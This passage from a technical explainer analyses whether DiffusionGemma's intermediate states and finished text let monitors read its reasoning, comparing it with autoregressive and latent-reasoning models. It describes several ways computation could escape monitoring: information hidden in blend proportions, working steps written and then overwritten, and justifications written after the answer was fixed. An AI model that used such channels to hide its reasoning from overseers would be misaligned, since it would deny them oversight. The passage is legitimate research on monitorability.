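Self-conditioning complicates this because DiffusionGemma passes blended token vectors (the matrix S) from one step to the next along with the canvas. Engels and colleagues calculated the depth for a context of 256,000 tokens twice, first treating the states between steps as readable and then as unreadable. The row for 16 steps is calculated from their figures.

| Model and assumption | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
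|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states unreadable, 16 steps | about 210,000 | 9.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, states unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The headline ratio of 28.6 is for a canvas that takes all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16. The published bounds come to 23,571 for the first step and 12,435 for each later step. At 12 steps, the total would be about 160,000, or 7.6 times Gemma 4's.

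The absolute numbers are less reliable than they look. The bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B is higher than the 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, a dense model. Engels and colleagues explain that the calculator counts a sorting step that mixture-of-experts models use to send tokens to their experts. This step adds no real depth, because it serves only efficiency and the program later undoes it. Counting it probably inflates the figure for the 26B model more than the figure for a DiffusionGemma step, because a 256,000-token context takes longer to sort than a 256-token canvas. Without the error, the ratio for unreadable states might be closer to 48, the number of steps.

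In either case, the opaque chain ends with each canvas, because the next canvas receives only the finished tokens. By this measure, a 16-canvas answer is therefore no deeper than a one-canvas answer, apart from the small effect of the longer context. A design with larger canvases and more steps on each would lose some of this protection.

The low figure of 23,571 also applies only if someone records the intermediate states. With an autoregressive model, reading the finished text is enough, because it contains every token that one step passed to the next. The finished text from basic masked diffusion also contains all these tokens, because a filled position never changes, but it doesn't show the order in which they appeared. DiffusionGemma overwrites its tokens, so the finished canvas doesn't preserve the earlier ones. If a monitor sees only that canvas, all the steps that produced it count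 as happening between one readable state and the next, even if a reader could have understood each intermediate state.

Even when a model's intermediate states are readable, they may not explain its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose canvas reads "The answer is 8" after one step and "The answer is 7" after the next. A reader can see that the model changed its best guess, but not why. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, the ability to understand such states, from algorithmic transparency, the ability to reconstruct from them how the model reached its output. Opaque serial depth covers only variable transparency. An autoregressive chain of thought usually has both, because the model imitates how people explain their reasoning step by step.

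### A stricter standard for what counts as text

The result of this calculation depends on which states count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether researchers can use the state to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or asking whether training pushed the state to resemble human writing. Both methods require judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe blends of token vectors, like the rows of S, as still readable when the blends consist of ordinary tokens and training has not changed. DiffusionGemma does not fit this description neatly, because it learned to use S during its conversion from Gemma 4 and then went through reinforcement learning.

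*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that leaves less room for judgement. Its measure, NLS depth, is a version of opaque serial depth in which a state breaks the chain only if it is "natural-language-rooted". Pretraining must have taught the model to produce output that humans can understand at that point, such as prose, code or images. The state may contain only symbols that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few with an obvious function, such as an end marker. Developers must not have changed the model to treat those symbols as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal vectors.

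One proposed test for overseeing a model's reasoning is that training must not send corrections from later steps back to earlier ones through the state passed between them. Choosing a token normally blocks such corrections, but passing a vector lets them through. Over time, these corrections could reshape the vector into whatever most helps the next step, with no pressure to keep it understandable.

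The rule gives different results for diffusion models that look very similar from outside. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens and blanks between steps, so their NLS depth is about that of one pass. DiffusionGemma's is much higher because of S. Suppose a row of S blends "mat" at 0.55 with "drawer" at 0.45. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reasoning, a person can read this as an unsettled choice between two words. Sheffield and colleagues would not count the blend as text, because no document in pretraining contained a word that was 55% "mat". The model could learn to use the exact proportions to carry information that the two words don't.

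The same network can have a low or high NLS depth depending on how it generates text. LLaDA's is low with its standard sampling program, but adding the soft tokens described earlier would make it high, even when the method leaves the weights unchanged.

The two groups chose different standards because they want to use the number at different times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask what people can understand in a given model, so evidence about the finished model can change the result. This is how DiffusionGemma can get a ratio of 1.1. Engels and colleagues support that ratio with experiments on S, although they concede that the argument is "not airtight". Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the safety research group Redwood Research, want developers to know the number before they decide to train a model. There is no model to test at that point, so the number can depend only on the architecture,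 the training plan and the intended use. They also doubt that methods for reading internal vectors will work as well on larger models.

Their rule has two drawbacks. It doesn't count vectors as text, even if researchers have learned to read them. It also counts a chain of thought as text even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, because nobody can know before training whether that will happen. Low NLS depth therefore limits how much a model can compute outside its written text, but doesn't ensure that people can understand the text.

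Sheffield and colleagues have doubts about their verdict on LLaDA and Dream. They suspect that text diffusion will produce less legible reasoning than autoregressive models do, especially after heavy reinforcement learning, because the model works on the whole canvas at once. One alternative they consider would also limit how much text the model may produce in each pass. A sentence would be acceptable, 10,000 tokens would not, and a 256-token canvas would fall somewhere in between. They left this limit out, partly because they do not expect it to matter much at present. A tight limit might also backfire by giving the model a reason to hide information in the few tokens it can write.

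Not every step in the count represents reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoregressive model, gets an unusually high figure because each of its 61 layers contains two normalisation routines with about 100 successive steps each, which adds roughly 12,200 steps. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it is very unlikely to contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. The two measures also count basic operations differently. Gemma 3 1B has a bound of 1,954 on NLS depth but 4,490 under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, so ratios are useful only within one measure.

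### Latent reasoning without diffusion

Some autoregressive designs go much further than DiffusionGemma in replacing text with vectors. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model can switch from writing tokens to a latent mode, in which the vector from the top layer becomes the next input. Training starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with vectors in stages. The loss rewards a vector for helping to predict the rest of the solution, but nothing requires the vector to preserve the meaning of the step it replaced.

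The early tests were small. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), which applies the method to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, reports that the original experiments on two sets of logic problems used GPT-2 and at most six latent stages, each adding one vector. DiffusionGemma makes more successive passes, averaging 12 steps per canvas. But S can contain only averages of token vectors, while training can make a COCONUT vector point in any useful direction.

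The difference grows as the reasoning gets longer, because the opaque computation in a latent chain doesn't end at a canvas boundary as DiffusionGemma's does. DiffusionGemma writes about 4,000 tokens per answer in thinking mode. If Gemma 4 reasoned in that many unreadable vectors, its opaque serial depth would be about 85 million, which is 140 times DiffusionGemma's worst case.

A newer design keeps the written text and adds vectors beside it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, point out that an ordinary model computes a large vector at the top layer, uses it to choose one token and then discards it. A token from Gemma's vocabulary carries at most 18 bits of information. A vector of 1,152 16-bit numbers, the size used in Gemma 3 1B, has room for about 1,000 times as much. Their model combines the previous top-layer vector h with the vector e of the token it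 has just written:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two results position by position. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the hidden vector gets through.

Wang, Cai and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the best version scored 73.1% on GSM8K, compared with 68.4% for an ordinary transformer trained on the same number of tokens and 70.1% for one trained on a trillion. The extra passes meant that pretraining took about 1.5 times as much compute, and the model processed each prompt twice. Before instruction tuning, a version of the model also tended to write shorter reasoning when it used the feedback. This would be expected if it kept some intermediate results in the vectors, which is what worries people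 who rely on reading the text. The effect was weaker after training on ordinary written solutions.

| Design | What one step passes to the next | Longest unreadable chain for Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Longest unreadable chain in NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive model | One token | One pass | One pass |
| LLaDA and Dream | Tokens and blanks | One pass | One pass |
| DiffusionGemma | Tokens and blended token vectors | One pass if the blends are readable | All passes on a canvas |
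| Autoregressive model that feeds back blended token vectors | Blended token vectors | One pass | All reasoning steps |
| COCONUT | Top-layer vector | All latent steps, unless the vectors prove readable | All latent steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | One token and the top-layer vector | Not rated | All generated tokens |

Wang, Cai and colleagues state that their feedback does not increase the asymptotic depth of generation. This is true of total depth, since writing T tokens takes T successive passes with or without the feedback. But the feedback does increase opaque depth. In an ordinary model, a written token interrupts the chain of unwritten computation after every pass. The feedback lets that chain continue alongside the text from the first token to the last.

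One of their experiments suggests that the trained model makes little use of this long chain. To restore a saved conversation, they tried to rebuild the model's stored keys and values from the text alone, using a few parallel passes over all positions. Three passes recovered them with an error of about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. If so few passes are enough, most of what the model needs is still in the text and a short stretch of recent vectors. The test covered only four answers of about 420 tokens each, from a small model whose training never used more than three passes in a row. Larger models trained by reinforcement learning with the feedback on could learn to depend on much longer chains. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a model that also feeds back the outputs of individual steps within each layer.

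Looped transformers are a milder case. They run the whole network k times before each token, which multiplies the opaque depth by k, but the chain of opaque computation ends when the token is written. Some reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models. They consider greater depth a plausible contributor, but the cause is not public.

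## Can the model's intermediate states be read?

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times Gemma 4's if people can read what one denoising step passes to the next, and 28.6 times if they can't. People can read the canvas, which consists of ordinary tokens, but they may not be able to read the self-conditioning matrix S, which holds a blend of token vectors for each position. Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from S to see whether the model still worked, then checked whether a reader could understand what remained.

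### Cutting S down to a few tokens

Each row of S comes from a probability distribution over about 262,000 tokens. In principle, a model could store information anywhere in that distribution, for instance in the ranking of thousands of unlikely tokens. To test whether DiffusionGemma needs such details, Engels and colleagues simplified the distribution before the program computed S from it. One filter kept the eight most probable tokens at each position. Another kept every token with a probability above 0.03, leaving at most 33 tokens and often just one.

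The kept tokens retained their exact probabilities, and the program spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the network gives "mat" 0.55, "drawer" 0.41 and "rug" 0.02, with another 0.02 scattered over other words. With the cutoff at 0.03, the row becomes

0.55 · mat + 0.41 · drawer + 0.04 · (average of all other token vectors)

The last term is practically the same whichever words the filter removed, so the next step cannot tell that "rug" was the third choice.

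Engels and colleagues tested the model with thinking mode on, using programming problems, contest mathematics and GPQA, and applied the filters at every position in every step. With either filter, the model performed as well as the unmodified model, but stricter filters lowered its scores. The lower scores could mean that the model needs the information stricter filters remove, or only that the altered S disrupts it. Engels and colleagues warn that training never included an even spread over unlikely tokens, so their test may exaggerate how much the model depends on the missing details.

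The partial replication described earlier supports the second explanation. Under strict cuts, the model often fell into a loop, repeating one token until it ran out of space for an answer. (It had the same fault after its first training stage, when it was limited to 48 steps.) To make sampling more cautious, the replication team raised the maximum number of steps from 48 to 96, started and ended at higher temperatures, and lowered the entropy bound from 0.1 to 0.02 so that the program accepted fewer uncertain tokens together. This prevented most of the loops, and the model kept most of its performance even when S contained only the single most likely token at each position.

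With one token per position, S is in effect a second draft of the text that anyone can read. It still gives the next step the network's best guess at the positions where the canvas has only random tokens. The result also partly answers the objection of Sheffield and colleagues that a blend could carry information in its exact proportions, because a single token has no such proportions. The filters of Engels and colleagues cannot rule out that possibility, because they preserve the proportions among the tokens they keep.

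However, the cautious sampler also allows more steps and settles fewer tokens in each, so the model can put more of its intermediate results on the canvas. The experiment shows that DiffusionGemma can solve these problems without the alternatives in S, but not that the alternatives are useless when the model has to finish a canvas in its usual 12 or so steps.

### What the remaining tokens are

A list of tokens is readable only if people can follow how the tokens relate to the text. To check this, Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma answer 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each answer could fill up to four canvases, and each canvas went through all 48 steps. At every step and position, the researchers took the tokens that passed each filter and put each one into the first category that fit. The invented examples below are for the position that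 becomes "under" in "She left it under the mat."

| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | Matches the finished token at this position | under |
| Adjacent token | Matches a finished token up to ten positions away | mat |
| Similar to final | Among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to the finished token here | beneath |
| Similar to adjacent | Among the 50 closest to a finished token nearby | rug |
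| Other | None of these | seven |

Closeness in meaning here is the similarity between two tokens' vectors in Gemma 4 31B's embedding matrix. The "other" category counts as unreadable.

Under the probability cutoff, more than 85% of the tokens fitted one of the first four categories even in the earliest steps. Most were guesses at the finished text, sometimes a few positions off. The top-8 filter left many more tokens in "other", particularly in late steps. By then the network usually gives one token almost all the probability, but the filter still keeps seven more. If the top token has a probability of 0.999, the other seven share at most 0.001, and which words they are is close to arbitrary. The tally counts all eight equally, so as many as seven of the eight tokens at a settled position could be classed as "other".

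Engels and colleagues point out that with the top-8 filter alone, those seven tokens could still carry hidden reasoning. The probability cutoff largely removes this concern, because it discards the tokens and the model does just as well on the benchmarks without them.

Although the categories are broad, random tokens would rarely fit them. A window of 21 positions, with 51 acceptable tokens for each, covers at most 1,071 tokens, or about 0.4% of the vocabulary. But common tokens such as a comma or "the" will usually match something within ten positions regardless of how the model was using them, which may inflate the share in the adjacent category.

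In a summary of the study, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), the same team suggests that the roughly 10% of early tokens outside the categories may be readable too. They could be guesses at a different wording, or intermediate results that never reach the finished text. The intermediate results would matter most to a monitor, but the classification can't separate them from noise because it only compares tokens with the final text. The team has asked for further work on tokens that the model is confident about but doesn't end up using.

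The classification therefore supports variable transparency. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also cites the study for the claim that readable vectors preserve the model's "algorithmic transparency", but Engels and colleagues don't claim this. They consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models, because readable snapshots don't explain how each one led to the next.

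### When the model computes with the alternatives

If the less likely tokens in S were only spare guesses, removing them would never change the answer. The replication team looked for exceptions, tasks in which DiffusionGemma uses one of these tokens to work something out, and found two.

In one task, the prompt asks the model to pick a capital letter from A to W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, DiffusionGemma usually answers "G, J". During denoising, S holds probabilities for various starting letters. The team paused the process and raised the probability of H in the first slot, but kept G the most likely. One step later, the most likely answer in the second slot changed from J to K, which is three places after H. The model had applied the shift to H, even though H was only its second choice for the first slot.

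They then raised several starting letters at once. The probabilities of the matching answers all rose together more often than chance would predict, so the model can apply the same shift to several letters in parallel. This ability makes latent reasoning attractive in theory but also worrying for oversight.

There is a simple way for a network to do this. If it represents the alphabet as points on a circle, moving three letters along is a rotation by 3/26 of a full turn. Rotation is a linear operation f, for which

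f(0.6 · G + 0.4 · H) = 0.6 · f(G) + 0.4 · f(H) = 0.6 · J + 0.4 · K

so rotating a blend of letters automatically gives the matching blend of answers. The team suggests this mechanism but did not look for it inside the network. It would explain why they found no significant effect when the task was to multiply a letter's position by three or to take an absolute value, since neither operation is linear. They also could not easily find similar parallel computation in other settings.

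The letter task shows only that the model responds to alternatives in S, because the researchers inserted the extra letters. In the other task, the model uses an alternative that the researchers did not insert. Asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words are the same in reverse order, DiffusionGemma starts with "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." This is not a palindrome, because the reversed sentence begins "all fall leaves". After a few steps, the canvas changes to "All for one and one for all", which is a palindrome.

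The second phrase starts with almost no probability in S and gains it gradually before replacing the first. When the team removed the second phrase's words from the distribution partway through, the switch could fail, so those less likely tokens helped produce the final answer. Keeping only the top token would have harmed the model's performance here.

In both cases, though, a person could see what was happening by looking at the most likely tokens. The letters were ordinary letters, and the rival phrase was made of ordinary words in roughly the right places. The replication team reports finding no sign that the model uses S for computation that is both complicated and unreadable. But the team searched only a handful of short tasks and looked for things it already knew how to recognise. A private code spread over many tokens would have been much harder to notice.

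### Do existing tools still work?

S covers only what passes between steps. Within each step, the network runs a full forward pass using internal vectors that it does not output. Interpretability researchers have developed tools for reading such vectors in autoregressive models. DiffusionGemma would be harder to oversee if the conversion from Gemma 4 had made those tools useless.

The tools carried over well even though the two models' internal vectors differed. When the replication team ran the same inputs through both models, the vectors became less alike with each layer. Further training and the switch to bidirectional attention each contributed to the difference. The tools' success suggests that much of what changed in the vectors has little to do with the concepts the tools detect.

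A probe is a small classifier that takes a vector from inside the network and estimates whether the text involves some concept. The team trained probes on Gemma 4's vectors for 56 concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait, with up to 1,024 examples for most of them. The same probes, unchanged, separated new positive and negative examples in DiffusionGemma nearly as well as in Gemma 4. Probes trained and tested on DiffusionGemma did slightly better when attention was bidirectional, but the model's longer training could also explain this. The team used only complete texts, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the probes would perform on a canvas that is still half random.

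A probe can detect a pattern that the network doesn't use, so researchers use steering to test whether a pattern affects the model's output. They average the internal vectors for examples that show a trait, such as happiness, and subtract the average for examples that show its opposite. They then add the resulting direction to the vectors in several layers while the model generates text. They did this for 11 concepts, producing one text with the direction added and one with it subtracted. A judge who didn't know which text was which had to pick the one steered towards the concept. Directions computed from Gemma 4 worked on DiffusionGemma in most cases. Because the judge only chose between two opposites, the test shows that steering moves the text towards the intended concept, but not how precisely it can control the text.

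Researchers also have to decide when and where to steer a diffusion model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) adapts sparse autoencoders, networks that break each internal vector into a small number of directions, each ideally corresponding to one concept. It steers the model by adding a chosen direction at every denoising step, either at all positions or only at those the model is updating. An autoregressive model doesn't offer this choice for text it has already written.

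### Reading the layers inside a pass

The logit lens is the simplest way to read a vector from the middle of a network. It skips the remaining layers and applies the output layer directly:

logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, norm rescales it as the network does before its output, and W_U is the output layer's matrix, which turns a vector into a score for each token. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the result is what the model would predict if its computation stopped at that layer. This result is meaningful only if the vector is already in the format the output layer takes as input.

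Engels and colleagues describe their filtering of S as an application of the logit lens. The lens is bound to work there because S comes from probabilities the network has just produced. They had much less success inside a pass, where they "struggled to get the logit lens working well" on intermediate layers. They list the reason for this difficulty as an open problem.

Diffusion may not be the cause. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier research found the logit lens unreliable in the early layers of ordinary language models, and the lens fails entirely on some, such as BLOOM and OPT. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applied the lens to four other diffusion models and measured how often each layer's top token matched the finished text. The match improved gradually over layers and steps in the two small models, but jumped at particular layers in the two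 larger ones, Dream and LLaDA. If DiffusionGemma behaves like the larger models, the lens would show very little until late in each pass.

The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference in format. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a network's output changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. Researchers compute this table from layer ℓ to the last layer, average it over many texts and positions, and use the average J_ℓ as a stand-in for the layers they skip:

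Jacobian lens = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, the method is the same as the logit lens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) credits the method to Gurnee and colleagues and describes it as finding, for each token, a direction linked to the model's tendency to output that token. The method can therefore detect words that the model has stored for later, as well as the one it is about to write.

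The replication team fitted this lens separately to Gemma 4 and to DiffusionGemma in each of its two attention modes, then tried each version on both models. Each test task had a known intermediate step, such as the rhyme a line of verse will end on, and the team scored each lens by how often the expected word appeared among its top 20 tokens. Lenses fitted to one model mostly worked on the other, and in one poem they revealed the rhyme a full line in advance. This fits the idea that DiffusionGemma's middle layers contain readable information in a format that the plain logit lens doesn't handle, although the team did not compare the two lenses directly.

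They also found a word at an earlier position than the one it occupies in the text. Bidirectional attention lets information flow leftwards, so anyone who wants to know what information the model has extracted from a word has to search the positions on both sides of it.

Engels and colleagues also suggest the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer by training it to match the model's final prediction. That training target is a drawback for oversight. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports the criticism that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer early instead of a problem's unwritten intermediate steps, which a monitor would want to see.

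### Why S is readable, and what could change that

The formula for S is one likely reason. It passes on only an average of token vectors, so it loses anything in the network's last vector that doesn't affect the token probabilities. Engels and colleagues say their results depend heavily on this projection.

The formula alone doesn't ensure that the tokens are good guesses at the final text, since a model could fill the distribution with unrelated words that only it could use. Training discourages this because assigning probability to unrelated words raises the loss. The released fine-tuning code also leaves S out of half the examples, so a model trained that way can't rely on S completely.

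The conversion from Gemma 4 probably matters too. DiffusionGemma inherited internal vectors that formed while Gemma predicted human text one token at a time, which would explain why probes and steering directions from Gemma still work. The replication team considers its results encouraging for diffusion models made from existing text models, which are cheaper to train and so more likely to be widely used. The team does not extend this conclusion to models built in other ways.

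No experiment has separated these causes. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear whether the transparency comes from the architecture or from the way this particular model was trained, and name several changes that could remove it:

- **More reinforcement learning on final answers.** This could make the intermediate states harder to read, as it can with a written chain of thought. DiffusionGemma stayed readable after its second stage, which included reinforcement learning, but that stage also made its predictions certain sooner and so left fewer alternatives in S.
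- **Larger canvases.** A model could then do a whole piece of complex reasoning before it had to finalize any text.
- **A different link between steps.** Without the projection, vectors could point in directions that match no token or mixture of tokens.

Interest in the last of these is growing with the revival of continuous diffusion that *Continuous diffusion language models* describes. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* notes that continuous models often drift into regions of the vector space that correspond to no meaningful text. There, a list of the nearest tokens would reveal little about the model's state.

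Some models' intermediate states can be read even without the projection. Engels and colleagues cite studies of latent reasoning models in which the logit lens recovered intermediate steps and changing the vectors altered the models' behaviour as expected. The replication team mentions CODI, an autoregressive design that compresses a written chain of thought into vectors, as a model whose state is not clearly a mixture of tokens. The team notes that such models have so far not performed better than those that reason in text.

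Developers who want to close the accuracy gap with Gemma 4 may still train for longer or start without an autoregressive model. Either choice would weaken the link to ordinary text that seems to keep S readable.

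## Does the finished text show how the answer was reached?

Unlike an autoregressive model's output, a finished DiffusionGemma canvas doesn't show the order in which its tokens appeared. Any of its 256 tokens may have influenced any other, and tokens that affected the answer may have disappeared before the end. This is why Engels and colleagues consider the model less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models, even though they could read most of what passes between its steps.

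Researchers followed DiffusionGemma's predictions step by step on a handful of prompts to see how it builds a canvas. The examples show what the model can do, but how often it does these things is still unknown.

### Text written out of order

DiffusionGemma can predict the length of an answer before it has settled the words. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it gave almost 100% probability to padding at every position beyond 55 after a single denoising step. The finished answer had 50 tokens. Engels and colleagues turn such predictions into an expected length:

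E[L] = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that position i is padding, so each position adds 1 − pᵢ, the probability that it holds text, to the expected length. For example, on a hypothetical canvas of five positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 3.1 tokens. When the number of sentences requested was varied, the estimate was close to the real length after one step and almost exact soon after. The length of a short explanation is therefore poor evidence of how much work the answer took, because the model may have set that length before generating the text.

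In another example, the prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. By step 4 the model's top prediction was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning below, including the square roots of the two endpoints, and changed the answer to 8. (The squares run from 21² to 28². Nine would be right if 400 itself counted.)

The finished text opens with 8 and then justifies it. If an autoregressive model had produced the same text, the answer could not have depended on the written reasoning. Here it apparently did, but a reader can't tell that from the text. The model also doesn't always correct an early answer. Engels and colleagues also saw it commit to one before the reasoning had settled, often where a different answer would have shifted all the text after it. A reader who finds a wrong answer can't tell whether the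 reasoning was wrong or came too late to change the answer.

The model can also write whole functions out of order. For a Python function that returns the longest contiguous subarray of a list, it wrote the function name and the markers around the code first, then the main loop, then the variables and comments that appear earlier in the function. This pattern recurred across many coding prompts. Because the model settled these comments after the loop, they are better read as descriptions of it, which may or may not be accurate, than as the plan a programmer would normally take them to be.

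### Alternatives and working that disappear

Sometimes the model predicts confidently that a word will occur but not where. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. When they asked for a function that classifies sequences of balanced brackets, the word "bracket" had some probability at many neighbouring positions in the function's description before it settled into its final positions. They saw no smearing when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which each number follows from the last by a fixed rule, because the model could not predict more than one number ahead.

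Uncertainty about length can also smear a whole passage across neighboring positions. At step 3 of the run on square numbers, the model treated a one-digit and a two-digit answer as about equally likely, and its most likely two-digit answer was 12. A second digit would push all the following text one place to the right, so the predictions contained two copies of the same passage, offset by one position. A step later, the model had settled on a one-digit answer.

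Someone who reads only the finished text loses little here, since the two versions differed mainly in spacing. The loss would be more serious if the model weighed two different arguments in this way and the text showed no trace of the one it dropped. Engels and colleagues suspect that this happens but found no convincing evidence. The palindrome in which one phrase displaced another comes closer to this, although each phrase was only seven words long. Even with a record of every step, sorting the overlapping tokens into coherent alternatives may be hard.

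In the most important example for oversight, the model uses a digit in its computation and then removes it from the text. The prompt asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is computed from earlier ones, but to replace the last digit of a term with "Gold" whenever that digit was 3. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model often put the 3 on the canvas, used it to work out the later terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms had stabilised. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, could not do the task without a chain of thought. DiffusionGemma also failed in some runs, where "Gold" stayed the second or third most likely token and never replaced the digit.

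Engels and colleagues call this intermediate-context reasoning. The model wrote the 3 as a step in the calculation, but the 3 does not appear in the output. A reader can recover it here because the prompt explains what "Gold" stands for. If a model replaced a working note with something unrelated, the finished text would not show that the note had existed. The example shows that a model can overwrite a working step within one canvas, on a task designed to make it do so.

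### Answers fixed before their reasoning

A model may also settle on its answer early and then write reasoning to go with it, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. Autoregressive models have some incentive to use their chain of thought, since the answer comes after it. A diffusion model can work out the answer over several passes and fill in the reasoning because its training text usually includes it.

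The team that partly replicated the work on DiffusionGemma looked for this in four kinds of problem: trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting, hard arithmetic, and chains in which the model computes a result and then transforms it. They recorded each answer's commitment time, the denoising step after which its tokens stop changing, and took the median of five runs. To measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, they held the chain of thought fixed on the canvas, replaced part of it with random tokens, and counted how often the answer changed compared with runs that kept the original intact. Three language models rated each problem's difficulty from only the problem and its correct answer.

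All three measures rose together. On easy problems, the answer tended to settle early and stay the same despite the scrambling. On hard problems, it settled late and often changed when the reasoning changed. The team also tracked entropy over one run of each problem. Answers that did not depend on the reasoning became certain before the reasoning did, while answers that depended on it stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled.

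This pattern is reassuring because the problems that most need checking are the ones where the answer depends on the text. But the evidence has gaps. Random tokens may disrupt the network as well as remove information, which would make the answer seem more dependent on the text than it is. An answer can also settle late simply because the model can't get it right.

Experiments on LLaDA show the last problem. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) hid several numbers in distracting text and asked the model for the value of a formula, with the answer placed before the reasoning in the text. The table shows the average step, out of 256, at which the whole answer was in place.

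| Formula | Most confident tokens first | Strictly left to right |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 |

When the model could choose the order, it produced harder answers later. But in the comparison of right and wrong answers, only one answer to the hardest formula was right, so the figure of 203 mostly reflects cases in which the model never became confident. Correct answers to the third formula appeared at about step 30 on average, well before the overall mean.

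There is better evidence that LLaDA uses reasoning placed below the answer. Yu and colleagues found that it scored about 55% on GSM8K whether the answer came first or last. Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model of similar size, scored only about 23% when it had to answer first. Dream lost much more accuracy than LLaDA but less than Qwen, perhaps because it started from an autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma also started from one, so its accuracy may also drop when the answer comes first.

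Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*. They checked when LLaDA's top prediction first matched the correct answer, even if the program had not yet placed that answer in the text. On GSM8K, this happened within the first half of the steps for 24.2% of problems when the program kept the most confident tokens, and for 97.2% when it kept tokens at random. Answer tokens also changed less often than reasoning tokens and tended to stabilise earlier.

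The higher figure does not show that the model answered without reasoning. With random order, tokens from every part of the solution appear early, and a few of them may be enough to reveal the answer. The two versions also differed in block size. The confidence-based version filled blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, which delays an answer at the end of the text, while the random version treated all 256 positions as one block. Li, Zhou and colleagues also counted only problems that the model eventually got right, which under random order are probably the easier ones.

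Fact-checking is a clearer case of the answer coming first. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave LLaDA 500 real claims with evidence and asked for a verdict and a short justification. The verdict settled within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Withholding the verdict until 90% of the reasoning was in place lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the justification overturned verdicts that had been right.

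Devasier then fixed a wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA write a justification for it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, mostly through faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. When the model had to choose a verdict from these justifications, with words that revealed the verdict blanked out, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% for justifications written by people. The verdict therefore formed before the justification but remained sensitive to it. A model can decide first and still use the reasoning, and a well-argued text is weak evidence of whether it did either.

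### The same problem in autoregressive models

Ordinary reasoning models also decide early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe to predict from a model's internal vectors whether the model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe could do this before the model had written any reasoning. Altering those vectors to push the decision the other way changed behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the chain of thought often justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also reports that a probe can predict a model's final answer before the reasoning begins.

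How much the text shows also depends on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what probes could read inside two large models with what a monitor could conclude from the text so far. It measured the gap between how fast the two became more accurate as the reasoning went on, with zero meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 0.417 on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and 0.012 on the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions that model's text lagged behind what the probe could read.

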